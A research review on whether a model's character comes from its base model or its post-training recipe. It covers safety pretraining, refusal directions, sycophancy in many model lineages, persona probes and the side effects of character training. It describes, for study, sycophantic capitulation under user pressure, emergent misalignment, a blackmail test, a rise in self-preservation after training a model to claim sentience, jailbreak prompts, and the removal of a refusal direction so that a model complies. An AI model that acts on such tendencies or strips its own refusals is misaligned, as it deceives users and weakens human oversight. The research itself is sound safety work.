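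The fine-tuning covered only cheese preferences, which either affordability or pro-American values could explain. On other topics, one model generalised towards affordability and the other towards pro-American values. A developer who tested only cheese preferences would have thought that the training had given both models the same character.

A simpler explanation is that reading pro-American documents makes a model more pro-American whether or not fine-tuning follows. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) separates this direct effect from any effect on fine-tuning by repeating the experiment on six models, with and without the cheese fine-tuning. It found strong evidence for the direct effect but only weak evidence that the documents change what a model learns from the fine-tuning. The effects also varied a lot between models. The reproduction could not use all of the original data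 and scoring code, which may explain some of the difference from the original results. For now, the experiment is better evidence that earlier values persist on topics the fine-tuning omits than that they affect how the fine-tuning generalises.

### Refusals that match until the next round of training

In the studies of AI documents and cheese preferences, post-training mostly did not target the tested trait. But nearly every post-training recipe directly trains models to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether differences in pretraining survive such training.

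The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on either raw web text or a modified version of it. In the modified version, a language model had rewritten harmful passages to explain their dangers. The researchers also turned the worst material into conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request, and into articles about why such requests are wrong. They then instruction-tuned all the models on general conversations and safety examples.

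Before instruction tuning, the model trained on raw text completed 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained model completed 11%. After instruction tuning, both fulfilled almost none. At this point the recipe seems to have erased the difference, as the third view predicts for a trait that SFT covers well.

The researchers then briefly trained both models on school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety. The model pretrained on raw text went back to fulfilling 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 8.4% for the best safety-pretrained version. That version had also learned to tag harmful text, and its instruction tuning included some tagged examples, so the two models' post-training differed slightly. A fairer comparison is with the version pretrained on the modified text without tags, which fulfilled 20.0%.

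The instruction tuning had therefore made the models behave alike without making them equally robust. Models that behave alike right after post-training may stop doing so if they are trained further, even on an unrelated subject.

Removing harmful text altogether did not have the same benefit. A model pretrained only on the safest passages fulfilled 43.8% of harmful requests after the mathematics training, more than the model pretrained on all the text. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. But in Tice and colleagues' study, removing text about AI made the model less misaligned, so the effect of removing text seems to depend on the trait.

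The timing of the safety data matters too. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same kinds of modified text but introduced them at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%. Until then, the models were trained only on safe text. All the models had the same post-training. With ordinary text generation, starting after 20% or 60% often gave the safest models, and the benefits were clearest after further training on mathematics. The same post-training may therefore have different effects on two base models trained on similar material in a different order.

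### Animal compassion after helpfulness and coding data

The mathematics training weakened refusals without containing any harmful requests. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether the subject of such later training matters. They started from a Llama 3.1 8B model midtrained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They trained one copy on 5,000 general instructions and answers from Dolly, a common helpfulness dataset, and another on 5,000 programming examples.

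A judge model then scored the answers to 30 English questions that involved animal welfare. In one question, a farmer asks how to manage wild horses that are damaging the land. The copy trained on Dolly recommended culling and fencing and estimated the cost. The copy trained on code also listed culling, but discussed humane alternatives and the ethical difficulties.

| Compassion score | After SFT | After GRPO |
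|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data | 35.7% | 15.4% |
| Coding data | 65.2% | 30.3% |

The model scored 60.2% before either kind of training, so SFT on code left the score roughly unchanged, while SFT on helpfulness data lowered it by about 25 points. The GRPO runs started from the same model, used different helpfulness data, and showed the same pattern. However, the helpfulness and coding runs used different reward models, so the subject of the data may not be the only cause of the difference.

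Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training draws on the same internal representations as moral judgement, while coding uses largely separate ones. Dolly contains few lessons about animals but many examples of how to answer a general question, and learning to answer in a plain, practical style may make a model less likely to raise ethical considerations. If so, a recipe can change a trait that its examples never mention, as long as they cover the type of conversation in which the trait appears.

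The evidence for this explanation is limited. The copy trained on Dolly also did worse on the test's control questions, scoring 22% compared with 56% before training, so it may simply have become a worse assistant. On a broader test of moral reasoning, the advantage for the coding data varied widely between two runs, each on 67 English questions. It was 25 points in one and less than 3 in the other. The study also has no copy of Llama that skipped the compassion texts, so it can't show how much of the 65.2% comes from midtraining and how much any Llama model would score after learning to code.

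## Do refusals and sycophancy follow the recipe or the base?

Nearly all developers train for refusals and many try to limit sycophancy, but few try to control how a model talks about wild horses or cheese. Refusals and sycophancy are therefore a fairer test of the three views. If coverage decides whether models match, refusal rates should match especially well across base models.

### Base models that already refuse

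In 2024, interpretability researchers gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48% of the instructions and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. Until then, many researchers had assumed that refusal comes only from post-training.

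The base model LLaMA 1 refused about half of the instructions, although its web text dates from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Base models trained on later web pages may imitate ChatGPT refusals that those pages contain, but this doesn't explain LLaMA 1's refusals. They were short and blunt, whereas its chat version gave long moral explanations. The other two base models often refused in the style of an assistant.

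Other researchers objected that Qwen and Gemma might not be base models in the usual sense. The developers of Qwen2, the version after Qwen 1.5, included instruction data and text from earlier Qwen models in its pretraining, and Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to reduce unsafe content. The details of Qwen 1.5's pretraining are not public. Assistant text in pretraining may well explain how the newer base models phrase their refusals, but LLaMA 1 suggests that a model can learn to refuse without it. The 48% figure is rough, because small changes to the prompt can change a base model's answers a lot.

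### The refusal direction

Post-training could strengthen these early refusals or replace them with something new. To find out, researchers look for a "refusal direction" inside the model. Each layer of the network represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers average h over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and subtract:

r = mean h(harmful) − mean h(harmless)

Adding r to the network's internal signals makes the model more likely to refuse, even when the request is harmless. To make it comply, the researchers remove the part of h that lies along r:

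h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r rescaled to length one.

In the 2024 experiment, adding the direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests, and a direction taken from the chat version also worked. Removing the direction nearly eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models but had little effect on LLaMA 1. In the two newer models, post-training therefore seemed to amplify a mechanism the base model already had.

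Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, extended the comparison to Llama 3.1 and Mistral. They found that post-training changes the refusal direction but hardly changes the direction that represents whether a statement is true. The post-trained model's refusal direction could control refusals in the base model, but the base model's refusal direction had only a limited effect on the post-trained model.

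A base model can therefore respond to the refusal signal from its post-trained version, but the base model's own signal no longer controls refusals well after post-training. Post-training must do more than amplify what the base model already had, so the recipe plays a larger role than the 48% figure suggests. The experiment doesn't show whether one recipe builds the same mechanism in two base models. Each network has its own internal coordinates, so researchers can't directly compare a refusal direction from Llama with one from Mistral.

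### Tülu 3 on three sizes of Llama

Safety scores are a more direct test of what happens to refusals when the base changes. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) published a complete recipe with data and code, and applied it to the base versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The recipe is SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards an answer only if a program can confirm it is correct.

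The researchers averaged each model's scores on six safety benchmarks. They also tested models that other developers built from the same bases, including Meta's instruction-tuned releases and Hermes 3.

| Average safety score | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, after SFT | 93.1 | 94.4 | 87.7 |
| Tülu 3, after DPO | 87.2 | 89.0 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3, final | 85.5 | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| Meta's recipe | 75.2 | 76.5 | 86.8 |
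| Hermes 3 | – | 57.9 | 65.8 |

The three final Tülu 3 models are within 3 points of each other, while models trained with the three recipes on the 70B base differ by as much as 30 points. For refusals, the recipe evidently matters much more than the size of the base. But the three bases come from one family, so this comparison can't show what happens when the pretraining text changes too.

The training stages also had similar effects on models of different sizes. The models scored highest after SFT, as we would expect if SFT settles most of a model's refusals. DPO then lowered the score by 5 to 6 points in the two smaller models and by 2 in the largest. This may be because the judge for the preference data rated answers on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, but not on harmlessness.

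### Harmful requests and harmless ones

Three of the six benchmarks contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get full marks on them. A fourth, XSTest, mixes 200 harmful requests with 250 harmless ones that use similar words. Lambert and colleagues report only the share of all 450 requests that a model handled correctly. The final 8B model made 30 mistakes, so it wrongly refused at most 30 of the 250 harmless requests, or 12%.

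| | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | Meta 8B | Meta 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (HarmBench) | 94.7% | 97.8% | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Jailbreak prompts refused (Do-Anything-Now) | 62.0% | 67.7% | 45.0% | 80.0% |
| Handled correctly (XSTest) | 93.3% | 92.4% | 92.7% | 87.1% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused (XSTest) | at most 12% | at most 14% | at most 13% | at most 23% |

Tülu 3 therefore didn't get its high scores by refusing everything that sounds dangerous. The upper limits for its two models are also close together, although the true rates could be further apart.

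The results on jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get around a model's training, give less support to the view that refusals follow the recipe. On these prompts, Tülu 3 did 17 points better than Meta's recipe at 8B but 12 points worse at 70B, so the recipe's effect seems to depend on the base. Meta may have trained its two models differently, though, which could also explain the reversal.

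Lambert and colleagues found that DPO lowered resistance to jailbreak prompts from 88.3% to 69.7% in the 8B model and from 93.7% to 69.0% in the 70B model. XSTest accuracy rose at the same time, from 90.4% to 92.4% in the 8B model and from 91.1% to 94.9% in the 70B model. DPO may have made both models more likely to comply in general, which would reduce refusals of harmless requests but let through more disguised harmful ones.

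### What changed between versions of the recipe

These models did not all receive exactly the same training. The table lists the main changes, along with those that the developers of OLMo 2, another open model family, made to the training for their own base models.

| Stage | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Llama 3.1, 405B | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Tülu 3 data | Same data, lower learning rate, larger batches | Data with more permissive licences, adjusted settings |
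| DPO | Separate preference data for each size | Its own preference data | Separate data for each size, partly written by OLMo 2 models |
| RLVR | School and competition mathematics, instructions a program can check | Competition mathematics only, 75 steps | School and competition mathematics, Tülu 3 prompts |

Even within the Llama family, Tülu 3 is therefore the same recipe only in the looser sense, because each model generates some of its own preference data. At 405B, Lambert and colleagues also dropped school mathematics from RLVR because the model already did so well on it, and they stopped that run early for lack of computing power.

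*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on OLMo 2, states that every stage of the Tülu 3 recipe transferred easily to the new models. This claim is about the stages as a whole, not refusals in particular. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model was trained on, describes how the preference data changed. The candidate answers came from 20 outside models and from partly trained OLMo 2 models. GPT-4o scored them, and the highest-scoring answer was labeled as preferred and one of the others as rejected.

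With so many changes, a difference in refusals between a Tülu 3 Llama and an OLMo 2 model could come from the base, the licences, the settings or the models' own answers. A clean test would be to train both bases on the original Tülu 3 data and report refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately.

*Olmo 3* evaluated a later model in the same series on the same set of safety benchmarks during development. The HarmBench score of its 7B reasoning model rose from 67.8% after SFT to 72.7% after DPO, whereas the score of the 8B Tülu 3 model fell from 98.4% to 94.4%. The two models differ in both base and training data, so the contrast can't be attributed to either one alone. But a developer can't assume DPO will always make a model more compliant.

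### Were early base models sycophantic?

Researchers first disagreed about whether base models are sycophantic at all. In 2022, a team at Anthropic reported that its base models strongly preferred answers that matched the user's stated view, and that reinforcement learning made little difference. A later test of OpenAI's base models found almost no such preference. On questions about language-processing research, davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time and davinci-002 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

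Differences in prompt wording and scoring did not explain the disagreement. Wording the prompt more like Anthropic's changed the two figures only to 56.7% and 52.6%. Counting how often the model favoured the sycophantic answer, instead of averaging the probability it gave that answer, produced similar results. Some suspected that Anthropic had already trained its base models to act as assistants, but one of the team's researchers ruled out the training method they suspected.

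The two groups had tested different base models, and newer evidence suggests that both could have been right.

### How often a model gives way, and on what

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 open model lineages from pretraining to release, covering 741 checkpoints, or saved versions. A lineage is the series of checkpoints that leads to one released model.

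Each test starts with a short first-person story. In one, the narrator bakes cookies with peanuts for a friend who has a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", and run every story with each. The user then states an opinion, issues a challenge such as "Are you sure?" or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. There are 240 stories, plus 240 factual claims for some of the checkpoints.

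The main measure, capitulation, is

½ Σ [ P(switch | opposing opinion) − P(switch | neutral remark) ]

The sum covers both possible first verdicts. Subtracting the neutral case matters because models also change their answers without pressure. One OLMo-3 7B pretraining checkpoint did so 46% of the time.

The researchers measured how much each model gives way on average across all the stories, and also kept the score for each story to see where it gives way. Two models with the same average can have very different patterns across the stories. In the peanut story, Hermes 3 8B's chance of switching rose from 12% to 94% when it was given an opposing opinion, while the chance for Meta's model rose only from 49% to 60%, although both models come from the same Llama base.

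In most lineages, the average sycophancy score was already substantial before post-training, but it rose at different times. In OLMo-3 7B, it jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps after the developers added instruction data in midtraining. K2-Horizon 3.7B was sycophantic from its first available checkpoint. Apertus 8B's score stayed low until SFT, which raised it from 10 to 27 points. Base models therefore differ widely in sycophancy, which could explain the earlier disagreement. Instruction data in pretraining can't be the only cause of these differences, because Apertus's pretraining text also contained some.

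Post-training then moved the average up in some lineages and down in others. In the 29 lineages where Huang and Cai could compare the base with the released model, the median size of the change was 11 points. Two recipes were applied to OLMo-3 7B. On the moral stories, the Instruct version gave way less than the base and the Think version gave way more. On factual claims, both gave way more. Post-training shouldn't be expected to have a single direction, because the term covers very different data, some of which may reward agreement and some firmness.

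### Why the pattern forms late

To find out where a released model's pattern comes from, the researchers tried to predict it from earlier checkpoints. They first used only how the earlier checkpoint answered without pressure, then added its capitulation on each item, and measured how much the prediction improved:

gain = 1 − (error with both) / (error with unpressured answers only)

A gain of 0 means the earlier pattern didn't help, and 1 means a perfect prediction. The table gives the gains for the moral stories when the user states an opinion. Its second row uses the best prediction from a model that shares the base but had different post-training.

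| Gain in predicting the released model | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | OLMo-3 7B Instruct | OLMo-3 7B Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the base model | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| From another recipe on the same base | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| From its own SFT checkpoint | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| From its own DPO checkpoint | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The base model has little stable pattern to pass on. During pretraining, a checkpoint's pattern was usually of little use for predicting even a neighbouring checkpoint's, with median gains between 0.01 and 0.13 in most lineages. The gains were 0.65 to 0.99 between neighbouring post-training checkpoints of the OLMo and Tülu 3 models. The average can stay high during pretraining while the stories that produce it keep changing.

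The SFT figures are better evidence than the DPO figures that post-training creates the pattern, because the last stage, RLVR, may barely change the model. In the 70B Tülu 3 run, Lambert and colleagues observed that the KL divergence during RLVR stayed well below 1, so the DPO checkpoint was already almost the finished model.

OLMo-3's RL-Zero versions skipped SFT and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The base predicted much more of the final pattern in these versions. When the researchers pooled all types of pressure, the gains ranged from 0.33 after training on instruction-following to 0.94 after training on mathematics. This fits the earlier argument that reinforcement learning preserves more of a base model's inclinations than SFT does, especially when the reward has nothing to do with the trait. The gains were lower, between 0.05 and 0.76, with the models'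 own chat format instead of plain "User" and "Assistant" labels.

The base model may also affect the trained model in ways that the base's own answers don't show. Adding the base's internal signals improved the prediction for Tülu 3 8B by 0.18. But signals from unrelated model families also improved it, by up to about 0.09, and the base's advantage over them may be due to chance.

The pattern results are strong evidence against the view that sycophancy simply carries over from the base. They are weaker evidence that the recipe determines the pattern, because Huang and Cai compared different recipes on one base but did not compare the same recipe on different bases. Two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds might also be sycophantic on different stories. The obvious next test is how well Tülu 3 8B's pattern predicts Tülu 3 70B's.

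### Lineages that share a recipe

The averages let us compare bases because developers applied three of the recipes in the study to both Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The table shows capitulation on factual claims in percentage points, first with plain speaker labels and then with each model's own chat format.

| Capitulation | Base | Tülu 3 | Meta | Hermes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, plain labels | 6 | 12 | 22 | 25 |
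| 70B, plain labels | 20 | 13 | 9 | 16 |
| 8B, chat format | 13 | 23 | 37 | 31 |
| 70B, chat format | 23 | 15 | 11 | 26 |

With plain labels, all three recipes made the 8B model more sycophantic and the 70B model less so. The chat format gave the same result, except that Hermes 3 slightly raised the 70B model's score. A developer who had tested Tülu 3 only on the 8B model would have wrongly expected it to increase sycophancy at 70B.

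The final scores don't follow the recipe alone either. Tülu 3's 8B and 70B models are 1 point apart with plain labels and 8 apart in chat format, while Meta's are 13 and 26 apart. Meta's model is more sycophantic than Tülu 3's at 8B but less so at 70B, so averaging across sizes to find the more sycophantic recipe would be misleading.

The OLMo-3 results depend on model size in a similar way. With plain labels, the Instruct recipe raised capitulation on factual claims from 39 to 50 points at 7B but lowered it from 35 to 29 at 32B. The Think recipe raised it to 68 at 7B and left it almost unchanged at 32B, at 33.

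These scores count any change of verdict under pressure, whether the model abandons a correct one or corrects a wrong one. The study's uncertainty estimates also don't account for variation between repeated training runs. Even so, a change of direction that recurs across several recipes and two families is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The four sizes of OLMo 2 had versions of the same recipe, so comparing them is more useful here than comparing lineages that don't share one. If Apertus and K2-Horizon differ, their bases, data and post-training may all contribute. After post-training, the larger OLMo 2 models' second verdicts depended much more on their own judgement of the story than the smaller models' did. The bases showed no such trend with size, so the recipe seems to have brought out a difference that the base models' answers hadn't revealed.

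SFT created most of the final pattern in the three smaller OLMo 2 models, but in the 32B model most of it formed during RLVR.

### Knowing the truth and resisting pressure

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) offers an explanation for the effect of size. The study covered 56 models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, and used questions that each model could already answer correctly. Each question offered the true answer and a plausible false one, and some prompts added pressure towards the false one.

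The researchers define a model's truth margin as

S = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

If the margin is S₀ without pressure and pressure lowers it by D, the model switches to the false answer when D is greater than S₀. A model can therefore resist either because it strongly favours the true answer or because pressure moves it little.

The type of pressure made a large difference. Models switched answers 55% of the time when an expert endorsed the false answer, 47% when the user was very sure of it, and 17% when the user was very unsure. Mentioning that the user was a professor, without endorsing any answer, had almost no effect.

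Instruction tuning mainly increased the truth margin, by a median of 10.75. It also made pressure move the models further, by a median of 2.67. Suppose a base model has a margin of 2 and pressure lowers it by 4, so the model switches answers. With those median changes, its margin would start at 12.75 and fall by 6.67 to about 6, so it would keep the true answer despite moving further. Much of the extra movement comes from the larger scale of the tuned model's scores. Relative to that scale, the researchers found no clear overall change in sensitivity.

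This benefit depended on model size. De Marez and colleagues compared 23 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using the type of pressure that worked best on each model. Tuning made 17 of them more robust and six less so. Five of the six had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the other was Qwen3-14B. Among models below 7 billion parameters, the switching rate typically rose by 42 points when tuning made a model worse and fell by 9 points when tuning helped.

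The margin grew with size in both base and tuned models, but 2.7 times as fast in the tuned ones. Sensitivity to pressure fell with size in tuned models and rose slightly in base models. When the researchers removed these two differences in a simulation, the interaction between size and instruction tuning shrank by about 80%.

In OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, tuning was harmful in the smaller models and helpful in the larger ones, while the other four families were less regular. The OLMo 2 models were trained with versions of one recipe, so their results support the view that the same training can change a trait in opposite directions on different bases. The two sycophancy studies disagree on the exact size at which the change happens. Huang and Cai still found increases in sycophancy at 7B and 8B, but they supplied the model's first answer themselves, while De Marez and colleagues tested only facts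 that the model already knew.

A developer who wants similar sycophancy across base models could therefore train directly for resistance to pressure. De Marez and colleagues argue that current post-training changes this resistance only as a side effect. Their results also suggest that training models to be less overconfident could make them more likely to give in when a user pushes back, because it would shrink their truth margin.

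## Whether matching answers mean matching character

In every comparison so far, two models trained with the same recipe may give the same test answers for different reasons, and so may differ in situations the test leaves out. With sycophancy, for example, two models can resist a user's pressure equally well, but a harder question or a more persuasive user could get different results from them.

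The three views disagree most about whether matching answers mean matching character. People who think the training recipe determines character will count matching answers as a success, while those who think the base model's inclinations survive will suspect that the match is superficial. They might compare it to the refusals in Maini and colleagues' models, which matched only until both models were trained on school mathematics.

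### Character as behaviour and character as cause

One reply is that character is just behaviour. If character means stable dispositions across situations, it is a pattern in what a model does. We call people honest because of how they act, without examining their brains. On this view, two models that would answer alike in every situation, including those nobody has tried, have the same character whatever happens inside them.

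The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a similar idea about belief. Under what he called the intentional stance, we can treat a system as having beliefs when that helps us predict what it does. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses the word "belief" in a similar way, without claiming that models literally have beliefs.

The opposing argument is that two models can give matching answers in tests and still differ in character, because nobody can test every situation. Suppose two employees don't steal, one because she is honest and the other because there are cameras. They behave alike until the cameras fail. Someone who defines character by behaviour can accept this example, because having no cameras is another situation, and the two employees would always have acted differently in it. So the practical disagreement is about whether looking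 inside a model reveals differences that a reasonable number of behavioural tests would miss.

### Reading what a model treats as true

Sturgeon and colleagues studied a case in which a model's statements can differ from its internal signals. They gave models the personas of ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Darwin in 1882 would have said that light travels through a substance called the aether. The researchers wanted to know whether a model that talks like Darwin also comes to represent this claim as true.

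They used a linear probe, which turns the model's internal signals at the end of a statement into a single score, much as the last layer of a reward model does. They fitted the probe to separate 800 true statements from 800 false ones, then rescaled the score so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They fitted a new probe to each fine-tuned model because fine-tuning can change which direction in the signals best separates true from false.

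For each persona, the test compared two kinds of statements that are false today: claims the person would have believed, and claims on similar topics that the person would have rejected. If training raises the scores of the first kind relative to the second, the model has moved towards the persona's view of the world. A general tendency to score falsehoods higher would not produce this gap.

The researchers also ran two behavioural tests. In one, they inserted a claim the persona would have believed into the conversation as the model's own earlier answer, then asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a further question whose answer depends on the claim. The table compares simple SFT on 300 in-character answers with the full Open Character Training recipe, whose personas had held up well in Maiya and colleagues' robustness tests.

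| | Llama 3.3 70B, SFT | Llama 3.3 70B, character training | Qwen 3 8B, SFT | Qwen 3 8B, character training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defended the false claim | 14% | 62% | 17% | 42% |
| Reasoned from the false claim | 35% | 70% | 26% | 54% |
| Gap in truth scores | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

After SFT, both models adopted the persona's identity about 98% of the time when asked about their name, birthplace and so on. Yet they usually gave up the false claim when challenged, often while staying in character. A developer who only asked the model who it was would have missed how readily it dropped Darwin's opinions. But the challenge was itself a behavioural test, so the result doesn't show that probes are necessary.

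Emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material such as bad medical advice makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics, gives a stronger case for examining a model's internals. A Llama model trained this way defended false claims 56% of the time, close to the rate after character training. But it also defended false claims about ordinary facts at high rates, so its persistence partly reflected a general tendency to stick to its answers. The probe's results were more specific to harmful claims. Truth scores rose most for claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities, by an average of 0.28, and hardly at all for ordinary facts.

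### Why the shift was larger in Llama

By the measure in the table, character training shifted Llama's truth scores about twice as much as Qwen's. Sturgeon and colleagues did not test why. Llama is almost nine times larger, but the two models also come from different makers and had different pretraining and post-training before the experiment. Repeating the experiment with a small Llama and a large Qwen would help show whether size is responsible.

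The difference also depends on how the researchers read the probe.

| Gap after character training | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| New probe fitted to the trained model | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Original probe, original scale | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Original probe, scale reset on the trained model | 0.39 | 0.08 |

With the original probe and scale, the two models are almost equal. Sturgeon and colleagues attribute Llama's low figure to the scale. If training brings true and false statements closer together along the old direction, the old scale will understate any movement between them. Character training did change Llama's truth direction greatly. Its cosine similarity with the original (1 means the same direction) was 0.40, compared with 0.82 after SFT. The behavioural tests also suggest a larger change in Llama, and these tests are probably better evidence than any one of the probe readings.

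A probe may also respond to something other than truth, such as how familiar a statement is, and training on Darwin's opinions might make Victorian claims more familiar to a model. In a related test, the researchers removed the direction that best separates claims the personas would have believed from those they would have rejected. Llama kept 61% of its gap and Qwen kept 78%, so this direction explains only part of the result.

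### Moral distinctions before and after post-training

Models already have internal structure before character training, some of it moral. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The models came from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters.

For each of five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), the researchers found an internal direction by subtracting average signals, much as others do for the refusal direction. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with a foundation scored higher along its direction than other posts. They measured this by dividing the distance between the two sets of scores by the scores' spread, so 0 means no separation.

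All seven base models separated all five foundations, with distances from 0.16 to 0.71. Post-training therefore did not create these distinctions, although at the lower end the two sets of scores overlap heavily. It did change them, and the changes differed between families:

- In Llama 3.1 8B, the distance for care rose by 0.35.
- In Mistral 7B, the distance for sanctity rose by 0.25.
- In Qwen2.5 7B, the distances for all five foundations fell, by 0.09 to 0.34.
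- In Llama 3.1 70B, no distance changed by more than 0.14.

Yu and colleagues link these differences to each family's training pipeline. But each developer used its own pretraining and its own alignment recipe, so the study can't show what one recipe would do to different bases. The falls in Qwen are also less certain than the rises in Llama and Mistral. The researchers measured each change at the layer where the base model separated the foundation best. This makes a fall more likely, and the separation may have become stronger at another layer.

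A model could also represent the difference between betrayal and rudeness and still put no weight on loyalty. To see whether the directions affect answers, Yu and colleagues added them to the models' internal signals while the models filled in a moral questionnaire. The same addition had more than three times as large an effect in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as in its base model, and about twenty times as large an effect in the instruction-tuned Mistral as in its base. In the instruction-tuned Qwen models, the effect was two to four times smaller than in their bases. Two models could therefore give the same questionnaire answers and react very differently to the same internal change. It is unclear whether they would also behave differently in conversation, because questionnaire answers predict behaviour poorly.

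In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal signals that test questions produced in pretrained and instruction-tuned models. From these signals, they could predict how well aligned the answers would be after narrow harmful fine-tuning. This is evidence that the starting model matters, but the signals also encode what a question is about. If every model gives misaligned answers to questions about power, for example, the prediction could succeed without reflecting anything specific to one base model.

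### Side effects of training one character

Training one trait can change others, and two models that match on the trained trait may differ on the rest. In 2026, *Side Effects of Character Training* measured these changes in the eleven personas that Maiya and colleagues had trained, scoring each persona on its own constitution and on the ten it had not been trained on.

The models responded to moral dilemmas. Other models in the group judged which of two responses fitted a constitution better, without being told which model had written each one. The scoring method, EigenBench, gives more weight to judges that score well on the constitution themselves. The Elo scores it reports here are relative to the untrained model.

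On average, a persona gained 156 points on its own constitution. The "goodness" persona gained only 15, probably because the starting model's maker had already trained that model to be helpful and harmless. The other ten personas, including the loving one, all lost points on goodness.

The most worrying side effect came from the sarcastic persona, which gained 140 points on the misalignment constitution, more than the 115 gained by the persona trained to be misaligned. When the researchers prompted the untrained model to be sarcastic, the link with misalignment disappeared. A prompted model and a trained one can therefore both be sarcastic and still differ on a constitution that neither was given. The misalignment scores need some caution because the method assumes that models which fit a constitution well are also good judges of it, and a misaligned model may be a poor judge in general.

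All eleven personas used Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct as the starting model. The study therefore can't show whether side effects differ between starting models.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, compared side effects in three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They trained each model towards 24 traits, one at a time, using SFT on the same 50 example answers per trait, and measured how the other traits changed.

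The side effects were similar but not identical. The changes in one model had a rank correlation of 0.71 with those in the other two. In all three models, training for cooperation increased compliance with harmful requests, and training a model to claim sentience increased self-preservation. Some of this agreement may come from the shared examples, which could contain hints of traits the researchers didn't intend to train, or from the pretraining that two of the three models share. But the team ran each combination only once, and chance variation between runs would lower the correlation. The true agreement could be higher or lower than 0.71.

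Qwen3.5-9B also tended to change in the same way whichever trait the researchers trained. On average, it refused fewer harmful requests and showed less care for the user, and its changes across the 24 traits moved it towards its base model. The correlation was 0.88, or 0.72 after allowing for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. Post-training may therefore have hidden some of the base model's tendencies without removing them.

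### When new conditions separate similar models

Models that give similar results on one test can differ under other conditions. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Gemma and Qwen models all easily followed a constitution given in the prompt, but Gemma took on the same character through training much more readily than Qwen did. A developer couldn't have predicted this difference from the prompted answers.

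A clearer example comes from *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), in which researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on data with different shares of harmful examples. They measured how far each copy's self-interest had moved from that of a copy trained on no harmful examples. The copy trained on 75% harmful examples differed by about 1 percentage point when it reasoned before answering and by 30 points when it did not. Anyone who tested only with reasoning on would have thought the two copies had almost the same character.

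Further training can also make models behave differently even if they had the same character training. *Context Awareness* fine-tuned the eleven personas in both Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. The researchers then asked unrelated questions and had a judge model count severely misaligned answers. The sarcastic persona gave such answers 5.3% of the time in Qwen and 17.2% in Llama. The loving persona gave none in 1,200 answers in Llama, while every persona in Qwen gave some. The two sarcastic personas may already have differed before the harmful training, so this is not a clean test of matching models. It does show that a persona relatively safe in one model can be dangerous in another.

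Other results suggest that matching behaviour often carries over. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to be evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up in one subject, and the trait also appeared in others, such as health and car maintenance. The pattern was similar across model families. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, the copies also matched on all but two of the chat tests. The exceptions were a blackmail scenario, where the copy that had read about aligned AI behaved better, and a test of concern for human well-being, where the copy that had read about misaligned AI did better.

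### Evidence that would separate the two positions

If two models behaved alike in every possible situation, no experiment could show that they had different characters, because any test that separated them would also show a difference in behavior. Researchers can instead test whether internal measurements improve predictions about situations nobody has tried yet.

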